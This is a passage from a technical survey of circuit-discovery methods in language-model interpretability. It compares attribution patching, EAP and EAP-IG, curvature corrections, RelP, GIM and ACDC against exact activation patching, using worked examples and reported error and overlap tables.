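EAP-IG on prompts fails completeness for deeper components because their activations do not usually move in a straight line when the prompt does. Suppose an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, a component computes $a=x^2$, and the metric is $M=a^2$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the gradient of $M$ with respect to $a$ is $2\alpha^2$, which averages $2/3$ over the path. The activation changes by 1, so the score is $2/3$, but the metric changes by 1. The formula would be complete if it multiplied each gradient by the activation's movement at that step, instead of multiplying the average gradient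 by the overall difference.

Moving the activation itself avoids this. If only one component moves, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

$$\int_0^1\nabla M(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta\,dt=M(a+\delta)-M(a),$$

which is the exact effect of patching that component. For a single component this saves nothing, since one forward pass gives the same number. The savings come from moving a whole sublayer at once, but then the scores are no longer individual patching effects. They are shares of the effect of patching the sublayer as a whole. For the attention heads of one layer, that effect is usually not the total effect either, because the residual stream carries information past them.

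Because attribution patching and EAP are incomplete, the random-guessing theorem does not cover them. The gradient's guarantee does not help much, since it holds only for small enough changes and the prompts determine how large the change is. Nanda expects the approximation to work best when the patch is small relative to the residual stream, as it usually is for a single head, and worst when it replaces the whole stream. One reason is LayerNorm, which rescales the stream to a standard size before each component receives it. LayerNorm cancels a change along the stream's current direction, so the gradient in that direction is zero, but replacing the stream can also change its direction substantially.

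The theorem covers the complete cases, such as EAP-IG on the input embeddings, if someone uses the scores to predict the effect of small changes near the clean activations. It does not cover questions about the full swap to the corrupted value, because the range then extends to the baseline. In the additive models that the proof uses, a complete and linear score exactly equals the effect of that swap, so errors about the full swap must come from interactions between components.

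### Two redundant components

Suppose either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour. A metric with this property is

$$M=1-(1-a_1)(1-a_2),$$

with clean activations $(1,1)$ and corrupted activations $(0,0)$, so the total effect is 1. Corrupting one component in the clean run changes nothing, because the other still works. Restoring one in the corrupted run brings back the whole behaviour. Integrated Gradients moves both together from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, and the gradient for each falls steadily from 1 to 0, so each gets $1/2$.

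The table compares this metric with one that needs both components and one to which they contribute separately.

| Metric | Drop from corrupting one | Gain from restoring one | Integrated Gradients, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: $1-(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$ | 0 | 1 | $1/2$ |
| Both are necessary: $a_1a_2$ | 1 | 0 | $1/2$ |
| Separate contributions: $(a_1+a_2)/2$ | $1/2$ | $1/2$ | $1/2$ |

All these numbers are correct. The first column shows what the clean run loses without one component, the second shows what one component can do alone, and the third divides the total effect between the two. But someone who sees only the scores of $1/2$ can't tell whether removing one component would destroy the behaviour, halve it or leave it intact.

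Attribution patching gives the exact patching effect in both directions in all of these cases, because each metric is linear in one component when the other is fixed. The five-step average that Hanna and colleagues use is less accurate. If the activations move in a straight line, the gradients for the first metric are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so each component gets 0.4 instead of $1/2$.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of a single component's gradient score as $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$ plus a smaller remainder, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$ with respect to that component's activation. Changing several components together adds cross terms between them. For the first metric, the individual errors are zero and the cross term is $-1$. Restoring both components therefore gains $1+1-1=1$, which no correction to the individual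 scores could have revealed.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats the three cases as OR, AND and ADDER logic gates. It proves that corrupting components can recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, and that restoring them can recover complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. It also proves that the smallest fully faithful circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate. A fully faithful circuit can therefore omit a component that could activate an OR gate on its own.

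Redundancy of this kind is common enough to matter. An attention head distributes a fixed total weight over the words it reads. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) shows that when several heavily weighted words carry similar information, lowering the weight on one shifts weight to the others and hardly changes the output. Nanda describes a harder case in GPT-2 small, where some heads do little until an earlier head fails and then take over its function. The effect of these backup heads depends on whether the earlier head is working.

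### What carries over from feature attribution

As with the loan applicant, the main danger is that a researcher can mistake a share of a total for the effect of a change. Here the mistake comes from interactions, but the proof of the random-guessing theorem uses models without interactions, so the table of three metrics is an analogy to the theorem rather than an instance of it. A first-order score can mislead in a similar way. A score of zero from the clean run estimates the effect of corrupting a component, and does not show that the component is idle or that restoring it would have no effect.

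*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* comes close to this argument without using the theorem. It notes that many gradient-based attributions are first-order approximations, sometimes poor ones, and that perturbing a model can push it outside its training distribution and produce unusual behaviour. It describes attribution patching as a faster alternative that works well in practice, but regards efficient and accurate attribution as an open problem.

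Srinivas and Fleuret's example, in which the ranking of two features reverses as the input moves away from the baseline, also applies when the features are two components and the scores come from Integrated Gradients. The theorem about retraining matters only if someone claims that a retrained model would use the same components.

The most important difference is that the user in the random-guessing theorem sees only the attributions, while a circuit researcher can also run the model. If a score looks doubtful, one forward pass gives the exact effect of that patch. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this kind of direct query as the alternative to attributions. It is easier here because it concerns one specific replacement instead of every change within a range.

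The developers of these methods recommend using them this way. Nanda suggests checking the highest-scoring components with real patches, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) propose attribution patching as a filter before activation patching. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first, then testing the remaining edges with ACDC, an automated method that uses real patches. Nanda adds that for such a filter, missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one. The later check can remove false alarms, but it doesn't test components the filter discarded.

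The check also has to measure the effect in question. When two components are redundant, exact corruption of either one alone gives an effect of zero, and only corrupting both shows that they matter. Testing every edge of GPT-2 small takes 32,491 patches, but testing every pair of edges would take about 528 million. Researchers can run any particular joint test, but they need some reason to choose it.

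### What activation patching can establish

Researchers treat activation patching as the reference for judging faster methods, but it has limits too. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims, lists three that patching studies commonly make: that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that the patch does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. Nanda gives an example of a misleading metric. If swapping two names in a prompt changes the metric from $x$ to $-x$, a patch that merely stops the model from preferring either name brings it to zero, which looks like half the behaviour restored.

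In causal statistics terms, patching estimates a component's natural indirect effect, the part of the prompt's effect that passes through that component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) warns that these estimates can hide interactions between components.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) works out which interactions can stay hidden. Suppose patching head B moves the metric by 0.5. Anyone who uses this number to explain the whole circuit assumes that B would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head, A, changed.

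Let $a$ and $b$ be numbers that summarise the two heads' outputs, and suppose that B's output depends on A's through $b=ma+c$. Patching A lets B recompute, so the experiment reaches only points on this line. Patching B leaves A at its clean value $a_0$, so the experiment reaches only points with $a=a_0$. The interaction

$$(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

is zero at all of these points. Adding any multiple of it to a proposed mechanism changes none of the results from patching one head at a time, but it does change the prediction for patching both. As in the proof of the random-guessing theorem, two models fit all the evidence and differ on the question.

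Single patches can determine only seven independent combinations of the ten coefficients in a cubic polynomial in two outputs, which leaves 30 per cent of the dimensions undetermined. With five components in linear connections, they determine 16 out of 56 and leave 71.4 per cent undetermined. Other kinds of connection hide less. In the idealised cases that Kadu and colleagues analyse, normalisation can hide only terms of degree five or higher, and softmax, which sets attention weights, hides no polynomial terms.

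Real networks do not follow these lines exactly. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single patches could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic mechanisms, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, patching both sites together gave a predicted interaction more than ten times larger in mean square than patching one site at a time.

They propose testing directly whether an effect carries over. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the metric when A's output is $u$ and B's is $v$, with 0 standing for the clean output. The *four-point transport contrast* is

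$$T=Y(u,v)-Y(u,0)-Y(0,v)+Y(0,0).$$

The interaction between A and B is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. For the two redundant components, corrupting both gives an interaction of $0-1-1+1=-1$, which is as large as the total effect.

Kadu and colleagues measured the contrast in a well-known GPT-2 small circuit. A typical prompt names two people, then repeats one name in saying that this person gave someone a drink, and the model has to name the other person as the recipient. Name Mover heads copy the right name to the output, and earlier S-Inhibition heads make them attend less to the repeated name. The typical contrast in a run had a median of 2.62 per cent of the Name Mover's usual effect, and the largest contrast in a run had a median of 17.4 per cent. In a replication on 24 new prompts, the contrast met both criteria for being small in all eight sentence templates.

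Single patches could not have given this answer. A cubic model fitted to them predicted the contrast with a median error of 7.45 logits (the units of the language model's raw word scores), whereas predicting zero gave an error of 0.010. Kadu and colleagues call the finding exploratory because the comparison with heads that have no known role was inconclusive, since most of those heads' contrasts were too close to numerical noise. The finding is also narrow because the test fixes the Name Mover's output. It shows that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively, but it does not test how the S-Inhibition heads change that output, which is their main role in the proposed circuit.

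## Measured errors of attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a single activation patch, which researchers can also measure exactly, so they can check its errors one component at a time. Syed and colleagues made an early comparison on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, scoring edges with EAP and with real patches. The two sets of scores had an $R^2$ of only 0.27, or a correlation of 0.52. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, from which they inferred that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two. But the low slope mostly reflects scatter, because the slope of an ordinary line of best fit equals the correlation when both sets of scores have the same spread. EAP did overestimate effects on the outlying edges they examined, where the metric changed more and more slowly as the activation moved towards its corrupted value.

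Even so, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering hand-found circuits on two of three tasks. A method can therefore choose edges well even if it estimates their effects poorly, although Syed and colleagues note that hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues looked for components with large true effects but small scores, since a filter based on the scores would discard them. They found two mechanisms that cause these errors in Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters.

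One source of error is saturated attention. An attention head compares the query at one token with the key at each token it can attend to, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1. When one weight is already close to 1, a small change in its score hardly affects it, so the gradient is almost zero. Suppose that corrupting a key lowers its score, relative to the other tokens, from 6 to $-1$. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.269, a drop of 0.73, but multiplying the gradient by the change in score predicts a drop of only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues avoid this error by recomputing the softmax exactly with the corrupted query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing so for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

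The other mechanism is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is $1$ and the indirect effect is $-0.9$, the total is $0.1$. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10 per cent, at $-0.99$, the estimated total is $0.01$, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores, which requires a backward pass for every layer.

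Of the three neurons that GradDrop helped most noticeably, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so a different mechanism must have hidden that neuron. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another.

Such misses were a small minority of the important components. To check the components that a filter discards, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of them and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the filter could have missed. However, they measured how quickly each method finds the components with the largest effects, not how accurately it estimates those effects, so their results support using attribution patching to filter components but not to measure their effects.

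### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang study the size of the error, which is the curvature term from the previous section, $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, plus a remainder.

Suppose the metric is $M(a)=2a^2-a$ and the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 1. The slope at 0 is $-1$, so attribution patching estimates an effect of $-1$. But $M$ rises from 0 to 1, so the true effect is $+1$ and the estimate has the wrong sign. The second derivative is 4, so the curvature term is $\tfrac12\cdot4\cdot1^2=2$. Adding this to the estimate gives exactly the true effect, $-1+2=1$, because a quadratic has no higher-order terms.

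Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the curvature term with the original estimate:

$$\tilde R=\frac{\lvert\delta^{\top}H\delta\rvert}{2\,\lvert\nabla M\cdot\delta\rvert}.$$

In the example, the score is 2. A score well below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, while a score near or above 1 means that accounting for curvature could greatly change the estimate's size or reverse its sign. To compute the score, we can differentiate $\nabla M\cdot\delta$ once more, which gives $H\delta$ directly without computing all the second derivatives. This takes about three times the compute of a backward pass.

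A score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. These included 89 per cent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large. The score is therefore better for choosing which estimates to check than for deciding which are wrong. Computing the score already includes the one-step correction, so flagging saves compute only on later steps, such as a more accurate correction or a real patch.

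One step can be too crude if the curvature changes along the way. In the saturated-attention example, the slope predicts a drop of 0.02 in the weight and the curvature term raises this only to 0.08, still far from 0.73. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and uses the slope and curvature at the start of each:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl[\nabla M(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K}+\frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\Bigr],\qquad a_{k-1}=a+\frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta.$$

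With five steps, the predicted drop is 0.75. If the curvature does not change too abruptly, the error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

The saving in compute is less clear. Correcting one component in isolation takes two backward passes per step, whereas an exact patch takes a single forward pass. Zhang and Wang describe computing the corrections for all components together, which takes much less compute. But if all the activations move together in that calculation, each correction includes interactions with the other components. For the two redundant components discussed earlier, the estimated drop in the metric from corrupting one would be $1/2$, when the true effect is zero.

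### Errors on names and facts

Zhang and Wang compared the methods on fourteen combinations of model and task. For each, they averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of the true effects. The table shows seven of the combinations. In the names task, the model has to name the recipient of a drink. The last column is for Integrated Gradients, applied to one head at a time with ten steps.

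| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | too costly |
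| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

On GPT-2 and Llama, five steps remove more than four fifths of the error on the names task. On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubles the error, because the patch is so large that the curvature at the starting point poorly predicts the rest of the path. Five steps remove this added error but leave most of the original error.

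The errors on factual recall are harder to explain. As the number of steps grows, both Integrated Gradients for a single head and the multi-step correction must converge to the exact effect of patching that head. But on Gemma-2-2B, both have an error of about 41 per cent. On Gemma-2-9B, going from one step to five changes the error by only 0.04 percentage points, although the theoretical upper bound on the remainder falls by a factor of 25. Integrated Gradients also levels off on the names task for Pythia-410M, with an error of 18.47 per cent after 35 steps. Either the metric jumps so sharply that evenly spaced steps miss the jump, or the estimates and the reference patches differ in some detail of what they measure. Zhang and Wang do not settle which, so it is too early to attribute all of the remaining error to curvature.

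A single large error can change which components enter a circuit. On the names task in GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which estimates its effect at 0.174 instead of 0.765. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads by estimated effect would miss it. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, which is above the 0.3 threshold for flagging a head.

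### Which components have large errors

The error depends strongly on the kind of component. In Zhang and Wang's broader tests, the median relative error for attention heads was between 4 and 7 per cent, compared with 42 to 45 per cent for the whole residual stream. This fits Nanda's expectation that the approximation works best for small patches and worst for the whole stream.

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. They found almost no correlation between the curvature of a neuron's activation function and the curvature of the whole network. Using the activation function's curvature as a correction gave errors above 750 per cent.

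Their own measurements are evidence against this explanation for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2 per cent when they patched a neuron's value before the activation function but only 4.3 per cent when they patched it afterwards. The network downstream is the same in both cases, so most of the larger error must come from the activation function. The formula they tested for the local correction also omits the downstream slope, which converts a change in the neuron into a change in the metric. By the chain rule, the activation function's curvature has to be multiplied by this slope. The downstream explanation is more convincing for attention heads, which they patched after the softmax. Anyone scoring neurons can avoid much of the problem by patching them after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues do.

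### Replacing the gradient

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older feature attribution method that passes the output's value back through the network layer by layer. Its rules treat some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the factor by which LayerNorm rescales the residual stream, and halve the result when a layer multiplies two signals that depend on the same input.

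RelP and attribution patching were both compared with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the names task, in eight models. RelP's estimates correlated better with the true effects, especially for the residual stream and the outputs of whole MLPs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The low figure doesn't contradict the good results that Kramár and colleagues got for attribution patching on single neurons, because they were already unsure that it would be a good approximation for components as large as a whole MLP. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimates are the right size, since estimates that were all half the true effect would still correlate perfectly with it.

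Holding the attention weights constant leaves out any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* makes this objection to an earlier method that also does this. Its own method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), lets the gradient pass through the attention weights but computes it as if attention were spread more evenly. This counters the redundancy described earlier, in which words with similar information make up for one another and leave the gradient close to zero. Spreading the attention to words with different information moves the gradient away from zero.

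GIM also holds LayerNorm's scale fixed and divides the gradients of products by the number of factors. For example, suppose a query is $4X$ and a key is $5X$, so their product is $20X^2$, which is 180 at $X=3$. Setting $X$ to zero removes 180, but multiplying the gradient, 120, by the distance, 3, gives 360. The gradient counts the effect once through the query and once through the key, so halving it gives the right answer. Adding the curvature term would also correct the estimate, since that term is 180 with the opposite sign.

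### Gradients close to a minimum

Even in a simple network, the choice of metric can make the gradient useless. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of nested brackets, using five random seeds. He replaced each component's activation with its dataset average and compared the resulting change in training loss with the attribution patching estimate. The correlations for the five seeds were $-0.218$, $-0.194$, $-0.632$, $0.110$ and $0.585$. On a fully trained Pythia-70M, the correlation was 0.05.

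Training pushes the loss towards a minimum, where the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. Almost any large change then raises the loss, but the gradient does not predict this increase. Edge attribution patching (EAP) fails with the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the same reason.

The evidence for a negative relationship is weak. Each of the five correlations for the small transformer covers only ten components, so its magnitude must reach about 0.63 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only one does. The Pythia figure covers six layers. It is safer to conclude that the estimates were uninformative than that they were systematically backwards. The result also concerns the average training loss, whereas circuit researchers more often use the difference between the scores of two possible answers, which training does not minimize.

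McCann found that Integrated Gradients with 32 steps restored the correlation to more than 0.9995 on the small transformer and 0.98 on Pythia. He acknowledges that completeness guarantees this agreement for a single component, so the result confirms only that the calculation is accurate.

### Correcting with a few exact patches

Researchers with a limited budget for patching usually use it on the components with the highest scores. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead use part of the budget to learn about the errors. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on two patterns. The errors of many components tend to have the same sign on a given prompt, and each component's error tends to be similar across prompts for the same task.

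One way to correct the estimates for a single prompt is to patch a sample of components with both high and low scores, take the median error, and add it to every unchecked estimate. The remaining computing time is used to patch the components with the highest scores. In Gemma-2-9B, with exact patches for 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer, the average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when the same computing time was used to patch only the highest-scoring neurons.

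The sample has to be representative of the unchecked components. Taking the median error from the highest-scoring components instead nearly doubled the average error on two of three tasks. The correction adds the same number to every unchecked estimate, which doesn't change their order, so it improves the estimated effect sizes more than the ranking.

One correction, meant for use on many prompts, relies on each head's average error, estimated from a few calibration prompts. On factual recall in two Qwen models, it reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent without any exact patches on the new prompts. On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52 per cent. The measurements came from cases where a head's estimate was large, and its error there may not be typical of its error elsewhere. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true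 average error and is less than twice as large. Where it helped, the calibration is projected to save more computation than it used after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

In a comparison on Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had lower errors than Integrated Gradients and the tested curvature corrections. This suggests that when there is enough compute to run exact patches, using some of them to learn how the estimates fail can work better than refining each estimate mathematically.

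### Why papers rank the methods differently

Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but the paper that introduced GIM reports the best results so far on the circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Both findings can be correct because the two evaluations measure different things.

The *MIB* (2025) benchmark tests whole circuits. It keeps a method's highest-scoring edges, corrupts the rest, and measures how well the remaining circuit performs the task at several circuit sizes. It summarizes the results with two scores, CPR and CMD. CPR is higher when the circuit performs better, with 1 representing the full model. CMD measures how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's, so lower is better.

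GIM suits such a test because it estimates the effect of changing several components together. A method that accurately estimates the effect of corrupting one component at a time scores each of two redundant components zero, and a circuit that leaves out both would fail. GIM is designed to give both components credit, which counts as an error when scores are compared with the effect of a single patch.

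Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that, among the benchmark's original methods, the version of EAP-IG that blends the prompts performed best on average. Its CPR was higher than EAP's in all 11 combinations of model and task, averaging 1.56 against 0.93. The version that blends activations averaged 1.30.

A CPR above 1 means the circuit does better on the task than the full model, which can happen because CPR selects edges that help the behaviour and leaves out edges that hurt it. On the names task, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20 on Gemma-2-2B, so its circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour faithfully. In Zhang and Wang's runs of the benchmark, EAP-IG had a higher CPR than EAP on all three Gemma-2-2B tasks but a worse CMD on all three. Their multi-step correction beat both methods on both scores in five of the six settings they tested. *MIB* scores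 edges between whole attention heads and MLPs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that this is a coarser test than scoring neurons, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to neurons.

| Quantity scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Isolated effects of the five most important components | five-step correction beats attribution patching; GIM is usually worse than attribution patching |
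| Median error over all heads, Pythia-410M | GIM 2.6%, attribution patching 4.4% |
| Correlation with isolated effects, names task | RelP beats attribution patching |
| Task performance of whole circuits (CPR) | EAP-IG beats EAP; GIM beats EAP-IG |
| Closeness of whole circuits to the model (CMD), Gemma-2-2B | EAP beats EAP-IG |

The first two rows show that GIM's relative accuracy can change even when the standard is the effect of a single patch. Its estimates are better for the typical head but worse for the few heads with the largest effects, which matter most in a circuit.

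### Resemblance to errors in feature attribution

Attribution patching gives poor estimates when attention is saturated, for the same reason that the gradient at the input does when a function has levelled off. The slope is accurate at the point where it is computed, but the change is too large for that slope to predict its effect. Researchers can fix this with more computation, up to running an exact patch.

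The failure in the random-guessing theorem would remain even with a more accurate integral, because it does not depend on numerical error. The disagreement over GIM is closer to this failure than to numerical error, since it is about whether a score should describe one component's effect or its part in a joint effect.

Attribution patching often ranks components better than it measures their effects. When Zhang and Wang averaged the size of each head's score over prompts, the rank correlation with the true effects (Kendall's $\tau$) ranged from 0.35 on the names task in Pythia-410M to 0.72 on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, so about 68 and 86 per cent of pairs of heads, respectively, were in the right order. Yet on the factual recall task, the estimates for the top five heads were off by 52 per cent. The curvature correction hardly changed the overall rankings and helped mainly near the cut-off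 for including heads in a circuit.

On the same Gemma-2-2B task, attribution patching ranked the heads well overall but found only 47 per cent of the top five. It did much better on smaller units. Zhang and Wang also scored about 5,000 learned features in GPT-2, which are directions that a separately trained network had picked out of the residual stream. The first-order estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the features' true effects, so the curvature correction could do little to improve their ranking.

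## Whether different methods and repeated runs find the same circuit

Two researchers looking for the circuit behind the same behaviour can find different edges. They may have used different methods, or the same method with different prompts or settings. The model may also contain several subgraphs that can each do the task, and each researcher may have found a different one. Low overlap between the two circuits does not show which explanation is correct, and more data would help in some of these cases but not in others.

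The usual measure of overlap is again the Jaccard index, here applied to edges instead of words. Two circuits of 200 edges each share about 133 edges if their index is 0.5, and about 12 if it is 0.03.

### Gradient methods and ACDC

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the circuits that language models use to grade text, for example when a model rates a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5. They used a version of edge attribution patching (EAP) that treats a connection between two components as a different edge at each word. They repeated the search with a variant of EAP that replaces the gradient with RelP's coefficients, and for one task they also used ACDC.

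ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses real patches. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, corrupting one edge at a time. Let $D(C)$ be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's output probabilities and those of the current circuit $C$. ACDC removes edge $e$ for good if

$$D(C\setminus\{e\})-D(C)<\tau,$$

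where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. Otherwise it restores the edge and moves on to the next.

ACDC tests edges one at a time, so each test depends on which edges it has already removed, whereas EAP scores every edge in the intact model. This difference alone can produce different circuits. Suppose either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour. When ACDC corrupts the first, the behaviour doesn't change, so ACDC removes that edge. The other edge is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. EAP can give both edges a score of zero and drop them, while EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path, may keep both.

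The table shows the overlaps when each method selected 200 edges. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Methods compared | Edge overlap | Component overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | EAP version and RelP variant | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | EAP version and ACDC | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RelP variant and ACDC | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-3-12B | EAP version and RelP variant | 0.21 | 0.37 |
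| Gemma-3-12B | EAP version and ACDC | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | RelP variant and ACDC | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Feldhus and colleagues drew 500 random sets of edges of the same size from each method's pool, and set the chance level at the overlap that only 1 per cent of the random pairs exceeded. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods other than ACDC have an overlap of 0.31, which is 125 times the chance level. ACDC's overlaps with them are 11 and 13 times the chance level. These ratios look large because the chance level is only about 0.0025, or one shared edge between two lists of 200. ACDC shares only about a dozen edges with each of the other methods. On Gemma-3-12B, all three methods agree fairly well about which components matter and disagree mainly about the connections between them.

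The comparison with ACDC used only ten pairs of prompts because ACDC is slow. The other two methods were compared on larger samples, and their edge overlap averaged 0.43 over ten tasks on Qwen2.5-7B. On the sentence task, changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the data did. The two methods' circuits had an overlap of 0.37, while the circuits one method found on two halves of the data had an overlap of 0.65 to 0.70.

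ACDC and gradient methods also typically overlap by more than 0.03. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG on five Pythia models, using about a thousand training prompts for each circuit. The overlap ranged from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.28 in the largest, where chance would give about 0.01.

ACDC was also clearly better than EAP-IG in that comparison. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits had an accuracy of 88 to 96 per cent, while EAP-IG's circuits with the same number of edges had an accuracy of 2 to 15 per cent. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges as ACDC to recover half of the model's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that EAP-IG ranks edges independently, so its top edges may not connect into a working circuit. Two methods can therefore disagree because one of them has failed, and measuring the overlap between their circuits does not reveal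 this.

### One method with different data and settings

Méloux and colleagues trace the variation within one family of methods to the scores of individual edges. In GPT-2 small, they computed the exact patching effect of every edge on every prompt for two tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. EAP's estimates varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean.

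The variation in the exact scores reflects real differences between prompts, since an edge may matter more on some than on others. Averaging over more prompts reduces its effect. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5 per cent of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10 per cent, and the researcher needs 400 prompts to reduce it to 5 per cent. Keeping only the edges above a cut-off causes a larger problem, because an edge whose average score lies within a few per cent of the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit by chance.

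Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure the effect on whole circuits. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran EAP-IG on each. The tasks were the names task, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a year so that it is later than the one in the prompt. The table shows the average overlap between pairs of circuits and, in brackets, the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

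| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.34 (0.69) |
| Subject and verb | 1.00 (0.08) | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.69 (0.75) |
| Greater-Than | not given | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.33 (0.21) |

The averages are 0.561 for overlap and 0.440 for error. Méloux and colleagues take the high error to mean that circuits do not generalise well to small changes in the data, but their other results suggest a different cause. On the original data, without resampling, the same method gave errors of 0.65 and 0.69 on the names task in the two Llama models, almost the same as in the table. These circuits already failed on the original data, probably because they were too small, with only seven edges each. Their instability shows that the search was unreliable, but it is not evidence that the model contains several working circuits.

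The perfect score in the table also needs careful interpretation, because EAP-IG returned the same single-edge circuit every time on the subject-verb task in GPT-2 small.

Rewording the prompts seemed to affect the results less than resampling them, with an average overlap of 0.799 and an average error of 0.150. These averages leave out the subject and verb task, where errors were highest. For the five combinations of model and task that both tests cover, the average error is about 0.15 with rewording and 0.38 with resampling, and the average overlap is 0.80 with rewording and 0.43 with resampling. But the Llama models' errors on the names task drop from more than 0.6 with resampling to less than 0.2 with rewording. Wording alone can't easily explain that drop, so the underlying datasets may differ in some other way.

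Rewording a prompt can change the circuit found when it alters the labels that mark the prompt's parts. Feldhus and colleagues found that rephrasing the instruction changed their circuits about as much as using the other half of the data did. Also renaming the labels, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:", usually reduced the overlap between circuits by a further 10 to 25 percentage points.

Settings that have nothing to do with the task also affect the result. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on the names task several times with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it tested the attention heads within each layer. The order should not matter, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every run, and 608 appeared in at least one. We would expect this variation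 from the example of two redundant edges. EAP has no such order, but its circuits changed when only the names in the prompts changed.

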